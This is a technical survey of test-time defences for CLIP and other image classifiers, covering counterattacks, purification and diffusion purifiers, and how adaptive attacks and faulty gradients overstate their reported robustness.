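CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs, so that matching images and texts get embeddings pointing in similar directions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. The user can choose any classes without training the model on them, which is called zero-shot classification.

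Adversarial training can make CLIP more robust, but it damages CLIP's ability to classify many kinds of images. Xing and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets, including photographs, satellite images and textures. Undefended CLIP averaged 61.51% accuracy on clean images. After adversarial fine-tuning on a single dataset with a method called TeCoA, it averaged 40.25% on clean images and 26.54% under attack, with perturbations limited to only 1/255.

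### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues call their defence test-time counterattacks, or TTC. It needs neither a label nor the list of classes. Writing E for the image encoder, it searches for the small change that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖.

The idea is that an attack has trapped the image in a bad region of the embedding space, and that moving it far enough will let it escape. A clean image is not trapped, and moving it could only do harm, so TTC first tries to tell the two apart:

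1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length. This ratio is τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean, leaves the noise in place and classifies the result.
3. If τ is below 0.2, it takes N steps of PGD to push the embedding away from its starting point.
4. It adds up the perturbations from all the steps, with weights that grow exponentially, and classifies the result. With N = 2, the last step gets about 87% of the weight.

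Counterintuitively, the rule treats the more stable images as the attacked ones. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, which they call "false stability". Only stronger noise moved them substantially. Wu, Pan and colleagues had reported the opposite for their networks, where small noise affected attacked images more than clean ones.

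In Xing and colleagues' theoretical explanation, PGD moves the image along the directions the encoder is most sensitive to, while random noise has only a tiny component in any one direction and so should have little effect there. This does not quite explain the difference from clean images, because for noise that is independent at each pixel, the average squared movement depends on the encoder's sensitivity summed over all directions. One unusually sensitive direction would increase that total. The case for false stability therefore rests on the measurements, which cover 100 images from each dataset, attacked by PGD on plain CLIP.

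### Results on 16 datasets

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the 16 datasets. The attack is ten-step PGD. Xing and colleagues used two counterattack steps against the smaller limit and five against the larger one, so TTC has two clean accuracies. Transformation ensembling is an older method that averages CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped copies of the image.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked, ε = 1/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
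|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Random noise | 61.61 | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.35 | 12.01 | 0.53 |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62 | 13.81 | 1.19 |
| Transformation ensembling | 61.79 | 33.28 | 7.79 |
| TTC | 59.75 or 55.99 | 39.17 | 20.63 |

TTC did best under both attacks, although at 1/255 it was only six points ahead of a method without optimisation. Some large losses in clean accuracy do not show in the averages. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five.

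About three of the 20.5 points that TTC gained on average come from PCAM, where the gain means very little. PCAM is a set of tissue images with only two classes, so guessing would achieve about 50%. CLIP's clean accuracy on it is 52.02%. The attack at 4/255 reduced this to zero, and TTC brought it back to 47.39%, about the same as guessing.

The threshold of 0.2 is a compromise between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. At 1/255, lowering it to 0.1 cut accuracy under attack from 39.17% to 18.14%, because many attacked images then passed as clean. Raising it to 0.4 increased accuracy under attack to 44.52% but reduced clean accuracy to 47.75%. These losses suggest that τ does not cleanly separate clean images from attacked ones. *TTP* (2025), which proposes padding the image as a better test, reports that TTC detects attacks poorly and that its rule transfers poorly to other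 datasets and versions of CLIP.

In all of these experiments, the attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know about the defence. The same was true when Xing and colleagues added TTC to adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. TTC raised accuracy under attack from 26.54% to 29.06% for TeCoA and from 20.00% to 33.85% for FARE. Hedge Defense also raised the accuracy of robust networks under attack, until someone attacked the complete defence.

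Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might break TTC, and their appendix describes one. The attacker replaces the whole counterattack with a single step from a random starting point and runs PGD through that step:

max over x′ of L( E( x′ + δ₀ + η ∇‖E(x′ + δ₀) − E(x′)‖ ), y ),

where δ₀ is the random noise, η is the step size, and x′ has to stay within ε of the clean image. This is a short version of unrolling, and it needs second derivatives of the encoder. They give the formula but report no results for it.

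### Better signals and better directions

TTC uses a crude test for attacks, and it pushes the embedding away from its starting point without steering it towards a target. Later defences try to address one or both of these weaknesses.

| Defence | What it measures | What it treats as a sign of attack | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Movement of the embedding under random noise | Little movement | Pushes the image away from its current embedding |
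| MAC | Movement under random changes such as blur and rotation | A lot of movement | Pushes several versions of the image away, then averages |
| CSR | Similarity of the embedding before and after blurring | Low similarity | Pushes the image towards the blurred version's embedding |
| ATAC | Directions in which flips and rotations move the embedding | Similar directions | Shifts the embedding directly |

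*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (CVPR 2026) introduces the multi-view method MAC to address TTC's reliance on a single embedding that the attacker has already corrupted. MAC makes several altered copies of the image by shifting, recolouring, blurring or adding noise, and runs a counterattack on each. It multiplies each copy's counter-perturbation by a weight between 0 and 1 rather than switching it on or off. To calculate the weight, MAC alters the copy a second time, measures how far the embedding moves, and passes this distance through a smooth function. A copy that seems badly corrupted therefore gets a strong counter-perturbation, and a clean one gets almost none. Finally, MAC averages the similarity scores over all the copies.

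On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, MAC and TTC scored similarly against one step of PGD at 1/255, with 82.0% and 78.8%. Against 100 steps at 4/255, MAC scored 80.6% and TTC only 26.3%. In the formulas in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, the attacker maximises the loss of plain CLIP. The paper gives the choice of alterations as its main limitation, since those that suit ordinary photographs may not suit medical or satellite images.

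Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, give the push a target. Their method, CSR, applies a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and leaves a blurred image. Blurring hardly changes the embedding of a clean photograph, but it changes that of an attacked one a great deal, because the perturbation depends on fine detail. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is at least 0.85, CSR returns the image untouched. Otherwise, it takes three steps, within a limit of 4/255, to increase

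sim( E(x + δ), E(x_blurred) ) − sim( E(x + δ), E(x) ),

and keeps the best of the images it passes through. The first term draws the image towards the blurred version, and the second drives it away from where the attacker left it. Both contribute. On the general-object datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with only the first term, 44.7% with only the second and 69.8% with both.

CSR is also much faster than TTC on clean images because it usually stops after the blur test. It took 4.2 milliseconds per clean image, compared with 3.4 for undefended CLIP and 33 for TTC.

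*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) shifts the image's embedding rather than its pixels, and needs no gradients. It flips the image once, rotates it by four different angles, and records how each change moves the embedding. The five movements point in scattered directions for a clean image, but tend to point in similar directions for an attacked one. When the directions are similar enough, ATAC adds seven times the average movement to the original embedding.

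Other successors vary the same components. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds soft pseudo-labels, which spread the guess over several classes, to give the counterattack some information about the correct meaning. *FPT-Noise* adjusts the noise to each image and reports an average gain of 52.41 points at 1/255 and a loss of 1.12 points on clean images.

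### What "AutoAttack" means in these papers

Nie and colleagues report that CSR beats the best earlier inference-time defence by an average of 18.1 points under AutoAttack. They ran only AutoAttack's APGD component, for 50 steps, without FAB or Square Attack. Their formulas maximise the loss of CLIP without CSR, and they report no attack that runs through CSR. The 18.1-point gain was therefore measured against a transfer attack, which cannot find errors that CSR itself creates.

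The table shows their results as percentages for ε = 4/255, with the 16 datasets divided into four groups. R-TPT is an earlier defence that tunes CLIP's text prompts for each image.

| Datasets | CSR, clean | TTC, APGD | R-TPT, APGD | CSR, APGD | CSR, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 78.7 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 66.4 | 78.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | 74.8 | 0.0 | 42.8 | 60.3 | 75.4 |
| Scenes | 39.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
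| Specialised images | 39.0 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 32.6 | 43.2 |

CSR's average lead over R-TPT across the four groups matches the reported 18.1 points to within rounding. The lead is 38 points for general objects and about eight for scenes.

Xing and colleagues measured 20.63% robust accuracy for TTC at a perturbation limit of 4/255 with ten steps of PGD. Fifty steps of APGD reduced this to almost zero, even though the attack took no account of TTC. Much of TTC's apparent robustness at this limit therefore came from stopping the attack early.

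### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

Several of CSR's scores are higher under attack than on clean images. On a dataset of aircraft types, it scored 22.7% on clean images and 31.2% on attacked ones. ATAC's results are stranger, because Su and Balogh report higher accuracy under attack on all 13 of their datasets. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, accuracy was 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% on attacked ones.

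Real robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the clean image. *ReACT-CLIP* attributes the measured excess to label leakage. Suppose CLIP classifies a clean photograph of a Boeing as an Airbus. The attack uses the true label, so it lowers the image's similarity to the text "Boeing" even though the prediction is already wrong. The defence then detects the attack and reverses it, which moves the embedding towards "Boeing", perhaps closer than it started. The image now gets the right label and counts as robust, because the attack in effect leaked that label to the defence. A real attacker would have submitted the clean photograph, which CLIP already misclassified.

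On Country211, at least 49 of every 100 images must have been affected this way, since they were classified correctly under attack and incorrectly without one. *ReACT-CLIP* tested this explanation on another defence, Defend-CLIP, at its published settings. Defend-CLIP's reported robustness was too high, especially on the datasets where CLIP misclassifies the most clean images. The effect disappeared when the correction ran on unattacked images, so the correction alone does not produce it.

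Evaluations can avoid this problem by counting an image as robust only if the defended model also classifies the clean version correctly. AutoAttack has a similar effect because it doesn't change images that are already misclassified. That may be why CSR's accuracy under APGD is below its clean accuracy in all four groups, while its accuracy under PGD is above its clean accuracy in three.

Leakage can also make a defence look stronger than it is on images that CLIP classifies correctly. An untargeted attack pushes the image directly away from the true class, so reversing the push leads back to that class. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class, which reveals less about the true one. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept 60.1% accuracy under untargeted APGD and 45.0% under targeted APGD. TTC showed the reverse, with 0.3% and 6.2%, so the pattern depends on the defence. Su and Balogh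 acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, but report that it still beats earlier defences when they remove the flaw. They claim only "nontrivial" robustness against the adaptive attacks they tried.

CSR's accuracy figures are also inconsistent across attack strengths. On the general-object datasets, it kept 69.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 but 78.0% under 50 steps at 4/255. The larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher under it. The stronger attack must have missed adversarial examples that the weaker one found. Its perturbations probably left a clearer trace in the image, which made them easier for CSR to detect and reverse.

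### One measurement to separate clean from attacked

TTC, MAC, CSR and ATAC all decide what to do on the basis of a single number. In its simplest form, the defended classifier is

g(x) = f(x) if m(x) is in the range typical of clean images, and f(T(x)) otherwise,

where m is the measurement and T is the correction. In 2026, a paper at the ICML conference called *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* identified this as the weak point. It re-examined six recent defences for CLIP and found their reported robustness substantially overestimated. All six failed under basic adaptive attacks.

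It faults the assumption that clean and attacked images differ in m. The evidence for such a difference always comes from particular attacks. Nie and colleagues, for instance, compared clean images with images from ten steps of PGD on plain CLIP. On every dataset, CSR's measurement correctly ranked a randomly chosen clean image against a randomly chosen attacked one more than 95% of the time. The measurement detects those attacked images very well, but PGD's objective did not include keeping the blurred and unblurred embeddings similar, so the result does not show whether PGD could have done so.

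An attacker who knows about m can succeed in two ways. One is to find an image that f gets wrong but whose measurement looks clean, so the defence does not change it. The other is to find an image whose correction by the defence leads to a wrong label. The attacker can search for each kind separately and needs no gradient through the threshold.

If the attacker keeps τ above 0.2, TTC only adds random noise, which may give little protection. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at 1/255 was 3.86% with random noise alone, barely higher than with no defence.

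*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* proposes an attack built on this idea, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference). It produces a wider range of adversarial images, so that they no longer share the property the defence relies on. It uses little compute because it does not calculate the full gradient through the defence, and it can be combined with existing attacks to strengthen them. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various inference-time defences.

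Nie and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid their measurement. They found that about 90% of the attack gradient's energy lies in the medium and fine detail that blurring removes. An attack restricted to coarse patterns needed a limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as one using fine detail did at 2/255. Using a linear approximation of the encoder, they also show that a perturbation made of fine detail always lowers the similarity that CSR measures.

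This makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. CSR only requires the similarity to stay above 0.85, so the perturbation can contain some fine detail, and an attacker can weaken the attack to raise the similarity. A weaker attack could still succeed because CLIP's undefended accuracy is already close to zero at 1/255. Nie and colleagues found one attack that gets past the blur test by changing colours across the whole image. It exceeds the usual limit on each pixel, but it reduced CSR's accuracy to 3.7%.

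A simple statistic of one embedding is also unlikely to separate clean images from every attacked image in the ball. A measurement that did so would be a robust detector, and by Tramèr's theorem it would imply a robust classifier at half the distance. But no robust classifier for CLIP's range of tasks comes close to the accuracies these papers report.

New defences still rely on the same kind of evidence. *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) reports 60.7% accuracy under attack on ImageNet for a large version of CLIP, compared with 0.6% without a defence. It also plots how well its measurement detects attacked images on 16 datasets. Such a plot is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker was trying to make the images look clean.

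## Purification with a learned objective

The CLIP defences use CLIP's response to an image to decide how to treat it, and an attacker can shape that response. Purification brings in outside knowledge from a model trained on many images. The purifier changes each input to fit what that model has learned, and then the base classifier labels it. In the example on a line, knowing where clean inputs lie was enough to give an attacked input its true label. Nobody can write down where clean photographs lie, so that knowledge has to come from training.

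Five of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested in 2022 are purifiers of this kind. The table gives each one's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and the factor by which it multiplies inference time.

| Purifier | What it changes the image to achieve | Reported | Re-evaluated | Base classifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Similar outputs for two altered copies | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 |
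| Mao and colleagues | Altered copies that match each other but not other images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 |
| AID-purifier | A second network rates the image as unattacked | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 |
| Qian and colleagues | An auxiliary network rates the image as clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Yoon and colleagues | A denoising model finds the image more probable | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 |

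### Agreement between altered copies

Shi and colleagues' purifier solves

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_d of ‖ f(a₁(x + δ)) − f(a₂(x + δ)) ‖₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are alterations such as rotations and ε_d is the defender's own limit. The network learned to keep this difference small on the training images while it learned to classify them. A large difference at inference time therefore suggests tampering, and reducing it should bring the image back towards the training data.

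But this objective rewards agreement on any class. If an attacker gets the network to give the same wrong answer for both copies, the purifier has little to correct. That may be why so little of the reported robustness remained, although the purified classifier still classified 83.7% of clean images correctly.

The reported 51.02% came from running the one-step fast gradient sign method on the base classifier and transferring the resulting inputs to the defended model. In the original tests, this attack often lowered accuracy more than PGD, which takes many steps and should be stronger. Croce and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation was faulty.

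*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Shi and colleagues' objective and reports a similarly odd result. Ma, Fu and colleagues observe that attacked images usually get confident wrong labels, so their method first makes the classifier less confident and then more confident. In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues' purifier had 51.02% accuracy under the one-step attack but 70.37% under AutoAttack. Adding the new method raised the lowest accuracy under any attack to 58.29% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.07% to 78.82%. AutoAttack should not be weaker than a single gradient step, so this comparison is poor evidence of a gain.

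Mao and colleagues use a contrastive loss. They train a small network with it to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image, and different representations to copies of different images. At inference time, the purifier adjusts the incoming image in 40 steps to reduce the same loss.

The purifier needs other images for the comparison, and the released code takes them from the batch the attacker submits. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the purifier no longer improved on the base classifier, even under transfer attacks, where the original setup had gained 4.5 points.

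### Recognising an attacked image

AID-purifier trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell attacked images from clean ones using the base classifier's internal activations. At inference time, it adjusts the input image in ten steps to lower the discriminator's estimated probability that the image has been attacked.

Hwang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that raised the classification loss and fooled the discriminator at the same time, but it did no better than their ordinary attacks. Croce and colleagues had more success by attacking the complete defence with a BPDA gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

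| Test | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | SVHN, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier alone | 49.3 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| With purifier, direct attack | 43.8 | 18.2 | 29.1 |
| With purifier, transfer attack | 56.0 | 32.3 | 62.0 |

On the first two datasets, the purifier seems to raise accuracy by seven to nine points under a transfer attack, but it lowers it by five points or more under a direct one. It does improve accuracy on SVHN, where the base classifier was unusually weak. Standard adversarial training alone reaches more than 40% accuracy on that dataset.

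Qian and colleagues use an auxiliary network with one output that separates clean from attacked images and another for each class. The purifier changes the image in a single step of up to 16/255 so that the network rates it as cleaner. The base classifier had masked gradients and little real robustness, and the purifier added only 4.9 points.

In both cases, the defence stores its extra knowledge in a network that has its own adversarial examples. A discriminator learns what past attacks looked like, and an attacker who can differentiate through it can search for images that it steers towards the wrong class.

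### Following a denoising model

Yoon and colleagues' purifier relies on a model of clean images and needs no examples of attacks. If p(x) is the probability density of natural images, the gradient of log p(x), called the score, points towards more probable images. The density p is unknown, but a network can learn to estimate the score by training to remove noise from photographs, because removing noise also moves an image towards more probable ones.

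The purifier first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, to hide the attacker's changes. It then takes ten steps along the estimated score. It does all this ten times, with different noise, and averages the classifier's probabilities.

Croce and colleagues halved the reported accuracy by following the purifier's true gradient. The remaining 33.7% looks like a real gain over an ordinary network with no robustness, but they used only ten attack steps, and a longer attack might lower the figure further. The adversarially trained AWP network keeps about 60%, and it is also more accurate on clean images, at 88.25% compared with the purifier's 86.9%.

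### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. A diffusion model learns the score at every level of noise, from almost none to pure static. DiffPure purifies an image x as follows:

1. It shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise ξ, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · ξ. The smaller α is, the noisier the result.
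2. It removes the noise in many small steps. With h as the size of a step, each one replaces the current image u by

u + ½βh · (u + 2s(u, t)) + √(βh) · ξ′.

Here s is the estimated score at the current noise level t, β sets the pace, and ξ′ is fresh random noise.

3. It passes the final image to the base classifier.

Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 then becomes about 0.06, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. At any one pixel, the noise is about five times larger than the attack. But an attack's thousands of small changes can all push the classifier's output in the same direction, while independent noise mostly cancels out. If a classifier gives every pixel value the same weight, apart from sign, the attack could shift the weighted sum over a CIFAR-10 image by about 180, and the noise would typically shift it by about 18. Noise alone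 therefore doesn't erase an attack, and much depends on the denoising steps.

More noise also destroys more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) found that clean accuracy kept falling and robustness kept rising as DiffPure added more noise. *DiffAttack* (2023), which attacks these purifiers, found that moderate noise was best for robustness.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies how purifiers respond to small changes in their input. Given an attacked image, the purifiers weakened the perturbation or turned it in a consistent direction more often than they restored the original image, which they rarely did.

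### Why the first tests overstated DiffPure

The original evaluation used the "rand" version of AutoAttack because DiffPure gives a different result on every run. That version leaves out Square Attack, so nothing in the test would reveal that the gradients were poor.

The gradients in the original tests were poor because unrolling so many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. To save memory, the tests used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards. Numerical errors build up along the way, so the attack follows a slightly wrong gradient.

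BPDA with the identity is worse still, because diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares these approximations with more accurate gradients and recommends PGD with averaged gradients as the standard attack. When there isn't enough memory to compute an exact gradient, it uses a surrogate that runs the denoising in fewer, longer steps. *NADD* (2026), a newer diffusion defence, follows this advice. It uses only 38 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, which makes the full gradient practical to compute.

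The choice of gradient greatly affects measured accuracy. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that DiffPure keeps 81.40% accuracy under BPDA and 51.25% under PGD, both with averaging. With the same change of attack, Yoon and colleagues' purifier drops from 70.01% to 37.27%, close to the 33.7% measured in 2022. *ADBM* reports 45.83% for DiffPure with full gradients and many steps and runs.

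### Conflicting gradients and repeated tries

Averaging gradients over random runs can also make an attack miss changes that work. Suppose making a patch lighter fools half of DiffPure's random runs, and making it darker fools the other half. The average gradient is then close to zero, so the attack makes little progress, even though either change would succeed half the time.

Wang, Fu and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer* (2024). Their attack estimates which runs share a weakness and gives them more weight in the average. To save time, it differentiates through only one representative run and reuses the result for the others.

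They also measure robustness in two ways, after running each attacked image through the purifier ten times. The first measure is the average accuracy over the ten runs. The second counts an image as robust only if all ten runs are correct, since someone trying to get past a login check can resubmit the same image. The table gives both measures as percentages for 512 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255. LM is a purifier that optimises the image directly to reduce a diffusion model's error on it.

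| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten | LM, average | LM, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 87.77 | 74.61 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 | 55.27 | 27.54 |
| AutoAttack | 57.60 | 33.79 | 32.56 | 17.97 |
| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 | 17.99 | 9.38 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 16.15 | 8.01 |

For DiffPure, the AutoAttack row includes an extra loss from *DiffAttack* on the intermediate images, but the attack was still weaker than plain PGD. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found AutoAttack too weak against diffusion purifiers, and instead uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 runs per step. It still uses AutoAttack when comparing its defence with adversarial training.

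The "all ten" figures need to be interpreted carefully because the purifier's randomness causes errors even without an attack. With DiffPure, almost a quarter of clean images are misclassified at least once in ten runs.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that the supposedly exact gradients in earlier tests were faulty too. In some code, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code ignored guidance, an extra signal that some purifiers use to keep the result close to the input. The DiffHammer code contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate. Most tests had also averaged too few runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. After they corrected these faults, robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when they allowed for repeated tries.

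Diffusion purification is meant to always output what looks like a natural image of the right class. Their theoretical argument is that this holds only if the score network is correct, and the score network can itself be fooled. An attack that differentiates through the purifier can make the score network move the image towards the wrong class.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by giving the attacker the purifier's random choices. It finds that these defences rely on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and can do little to remove a perturbation.

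Kassis and colleagues propose purifying several copies of the image and taking a majority vote, which restores some robustness. They then defeat this defence too, with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and reduces accuracy to about zero. That attack limits the perceptual difference between images rather than the change to each pixel, so its result does not replace the figures for a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

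### TARO and the detached gradient

Wesego and Rooshenas treat purification as an optimisation. TARO adds noise to the current image at two levels and denoises each version. The noisier version gives a coarse estimate u_c, which should contain less of the attack but has lost detail. The less noisy one gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps the detail and perhaps some of the attack. TARO combines them into a target,

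u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

and moves the image towards it. It repeats this for several steps, with fresh noise. When γ is 1, the target is the fine estimate. In their tests, γ = 1.5 worked best under the usual limit on each pixel, so the target goes past the fine estimate and exaggerates the detail that the coarse one lost.

A variant, TARO-AA, adds a second network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. This comes from AAOpt, an earlier defence by the same researchers. The base classifier is an ordinary network with no robustness. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

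| Defence | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 85.54 |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27 | 71.09 |
| TARO-AA, two noise levels | 86.91 | 87.50 |

The approximate attack accounts for only one step of the purifier's optimisation, while the full attack accounts for every step. The full attack lowered plain TARO's accuracy by 17 points, so the 88.27% was far too high. Wesego and Rooshenas had checked for blocked gradients by removing an operation that stops part of the gradient in TARO, and accuracy fell only to 86.51%. But they ran that check with the approximate attack, which could not have shown the larger drop.

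A comparison between threat models supports the same conclusion. Plain TARO kept only 69.21% accuracy when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited to 0.5, a limit that DiffPure and adversarially trained networks withstand much more easily than 8/255 per pixel. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO struggles because these perturbations are smoother or more evenly spread. But a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2/255, well within the per-pixel limit. PGD under the per-pixel limit could therefore have used such perturbations, but seems to have missed them.

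The 87.50% for TARO-AA is harder to judge. It would put an ordinary classifier with a purifier about 14 points above the current RobustBench leader, but the full-gradient test covered only 128 images, and AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on DiffPure. TARO-AA kept 90.10% under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a version of DiffPure to zero, but that test used 64 images per trial. The results may reflect real robustness, or the long optimisation may still be giving the attack bad gradients.

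Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that such tests can go badly wrong. They re-examined CLIPure, which purifies an image's CLIP representation by optimisation. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%, but both fell to 0.0% when they computed the gradient correctly.

The fault came from a default setting in PyTorch, the library used for the test. An attacker who unrolls a purifier needs the second derivatives of its objective, but this setting omits them, so the derivative of each purification step becomes the identity. The test was therefore accidentally running BPDA with the identity, and it gave no error message. Averaging over more random runs cannot correct this. Setting the argument create_graph=True does, but it uses more memory.

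Wesego and Rooshenas do not rule out purification by optimisation, but they conclude that a figure measured without the full gradient should not be trusted. That applies to some of its newest competitors. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which removes randomness from the purifier, reports 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. It describes the attack's gradient as approximate and also runs the attack for up to 200 steps, but extra steps do little to strengthen an attack if the gradient points in the wrong direction.

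### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Image compression can also act as a purifier. It discards fine detail, which may include the attack, and then reconstructs the image. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several learned compression models on ImageNet, focusing on realism, or how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs. A model that only minimises the difference from the original tends to leave visible artefacts, while a realistic one generates plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree.

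Compression is fast enough to attack thoroughly. CRDR, one of Räber and colleagues' models, takes 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while a diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim takes over an hour. Räber and colleagues ran PGD through each of their models, and also tried BPDA with the identity and with a small network trained to imitate the compression.

One model, Hyperprior, was a clear case of gradient masking. Under 400 steps of PGD it kept 78.92% accuracy at 4/255, and 77.84% even at 16/255. Replacing its gradient with random numbers gave almost the same figures, so the gradient contained no useful information. With the imitation network, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0.98%.

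CRDR has a setting for realism, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on 5,000 images as the number of PGD steps increases. On clean images, its accuracy is 46.14% with low realism and 62.02% with high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
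| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

High realism helps at every number of steps. Better clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version keeps 17%. Räber and colleagues argue that this is not gradient masking, because the loss is about equally irregular for both versions and exact gradients usually worked better than substitutes.

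They also argue that the accuracy left at small limits must be real, since the same attack succeeds almost completely at large ones. This is weaker evidence, because in the two-value example the attack also succeeds once the limit is large enough, yet it misses an adversarial example much closer to the original.

### When more attacking stops helping

At 4/255, going from 10 to 100 attack steps lowered the accuracy of CRDR's realistic version by 15 points, while going from 200 to 400 lowered it by less than one. The attack was therefore still too weak at ten steps but had nearly finished by 400, which makes the remaining gain more believable than the 36.10% measured at ten steps. That 36.10% would have put CRDR ahead of two adversarially trained networks that Räber and colleagues list for comparison, which scored 33.20% and 28.04%, also after ten steps.

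An attack can level off for the wrong reason, as it did on Hyperprior, so evaluators should also check the direction of the search. The attack is probably failing if it does worse with an exact gradient than with a crude substitute, or if AutoAttack does worse than one step of gradient ascent.

Few papers on purifiers report how accuracy changes as the attack gets longer. One that does is *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. It differentiates exactly through the denoising steps, but still found that continuing the attack to 180 iterations, with an extra APGD run, lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by only 2.5. The test used only 20 pages, so the first drop could be anything from 2.5 to 30 points, but the shorter attack clearly overstated that purifier's accuracy.

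The main obstacle to computing exact gradients is the computing resources required. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to compute them with less memory through purifiers that take many random steps, and describes memory use and instability from randomness as continuing problems.

### Purifying for a robust classifier

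Most of these gains are over an ordinary classifier with no robustness. If a purifier adds information that classifiers lack, it should also help one that is already adversarially trained. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested this with three diffusion purifiers and two robust networks. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under whichever of four attacks lowered it most. GDMP is a guided version of DiffPure.

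| Base classifier | Alone | With DiffPure | With GDMP | With LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.0 | 51.75 | 58.26 | 56.48 |
| TRADES | 53.1 | 49.27 | 51.57 | 53.10 |

None of the six combinations beat the robust classifier alone. When an attacker could try ten times, accuracy fell to between 31.82% and 45.68%. With DiffPure and GDMP, the four attacks gave accuracies within four points of one another on each network, which makes those figures more trustworthy than those for purifiers on ordinary classifiers. With LM, the choice of attack mattered much more. PGD left AWP at 69.37%, so a test with PGD alone would have shown a nine-point gain.

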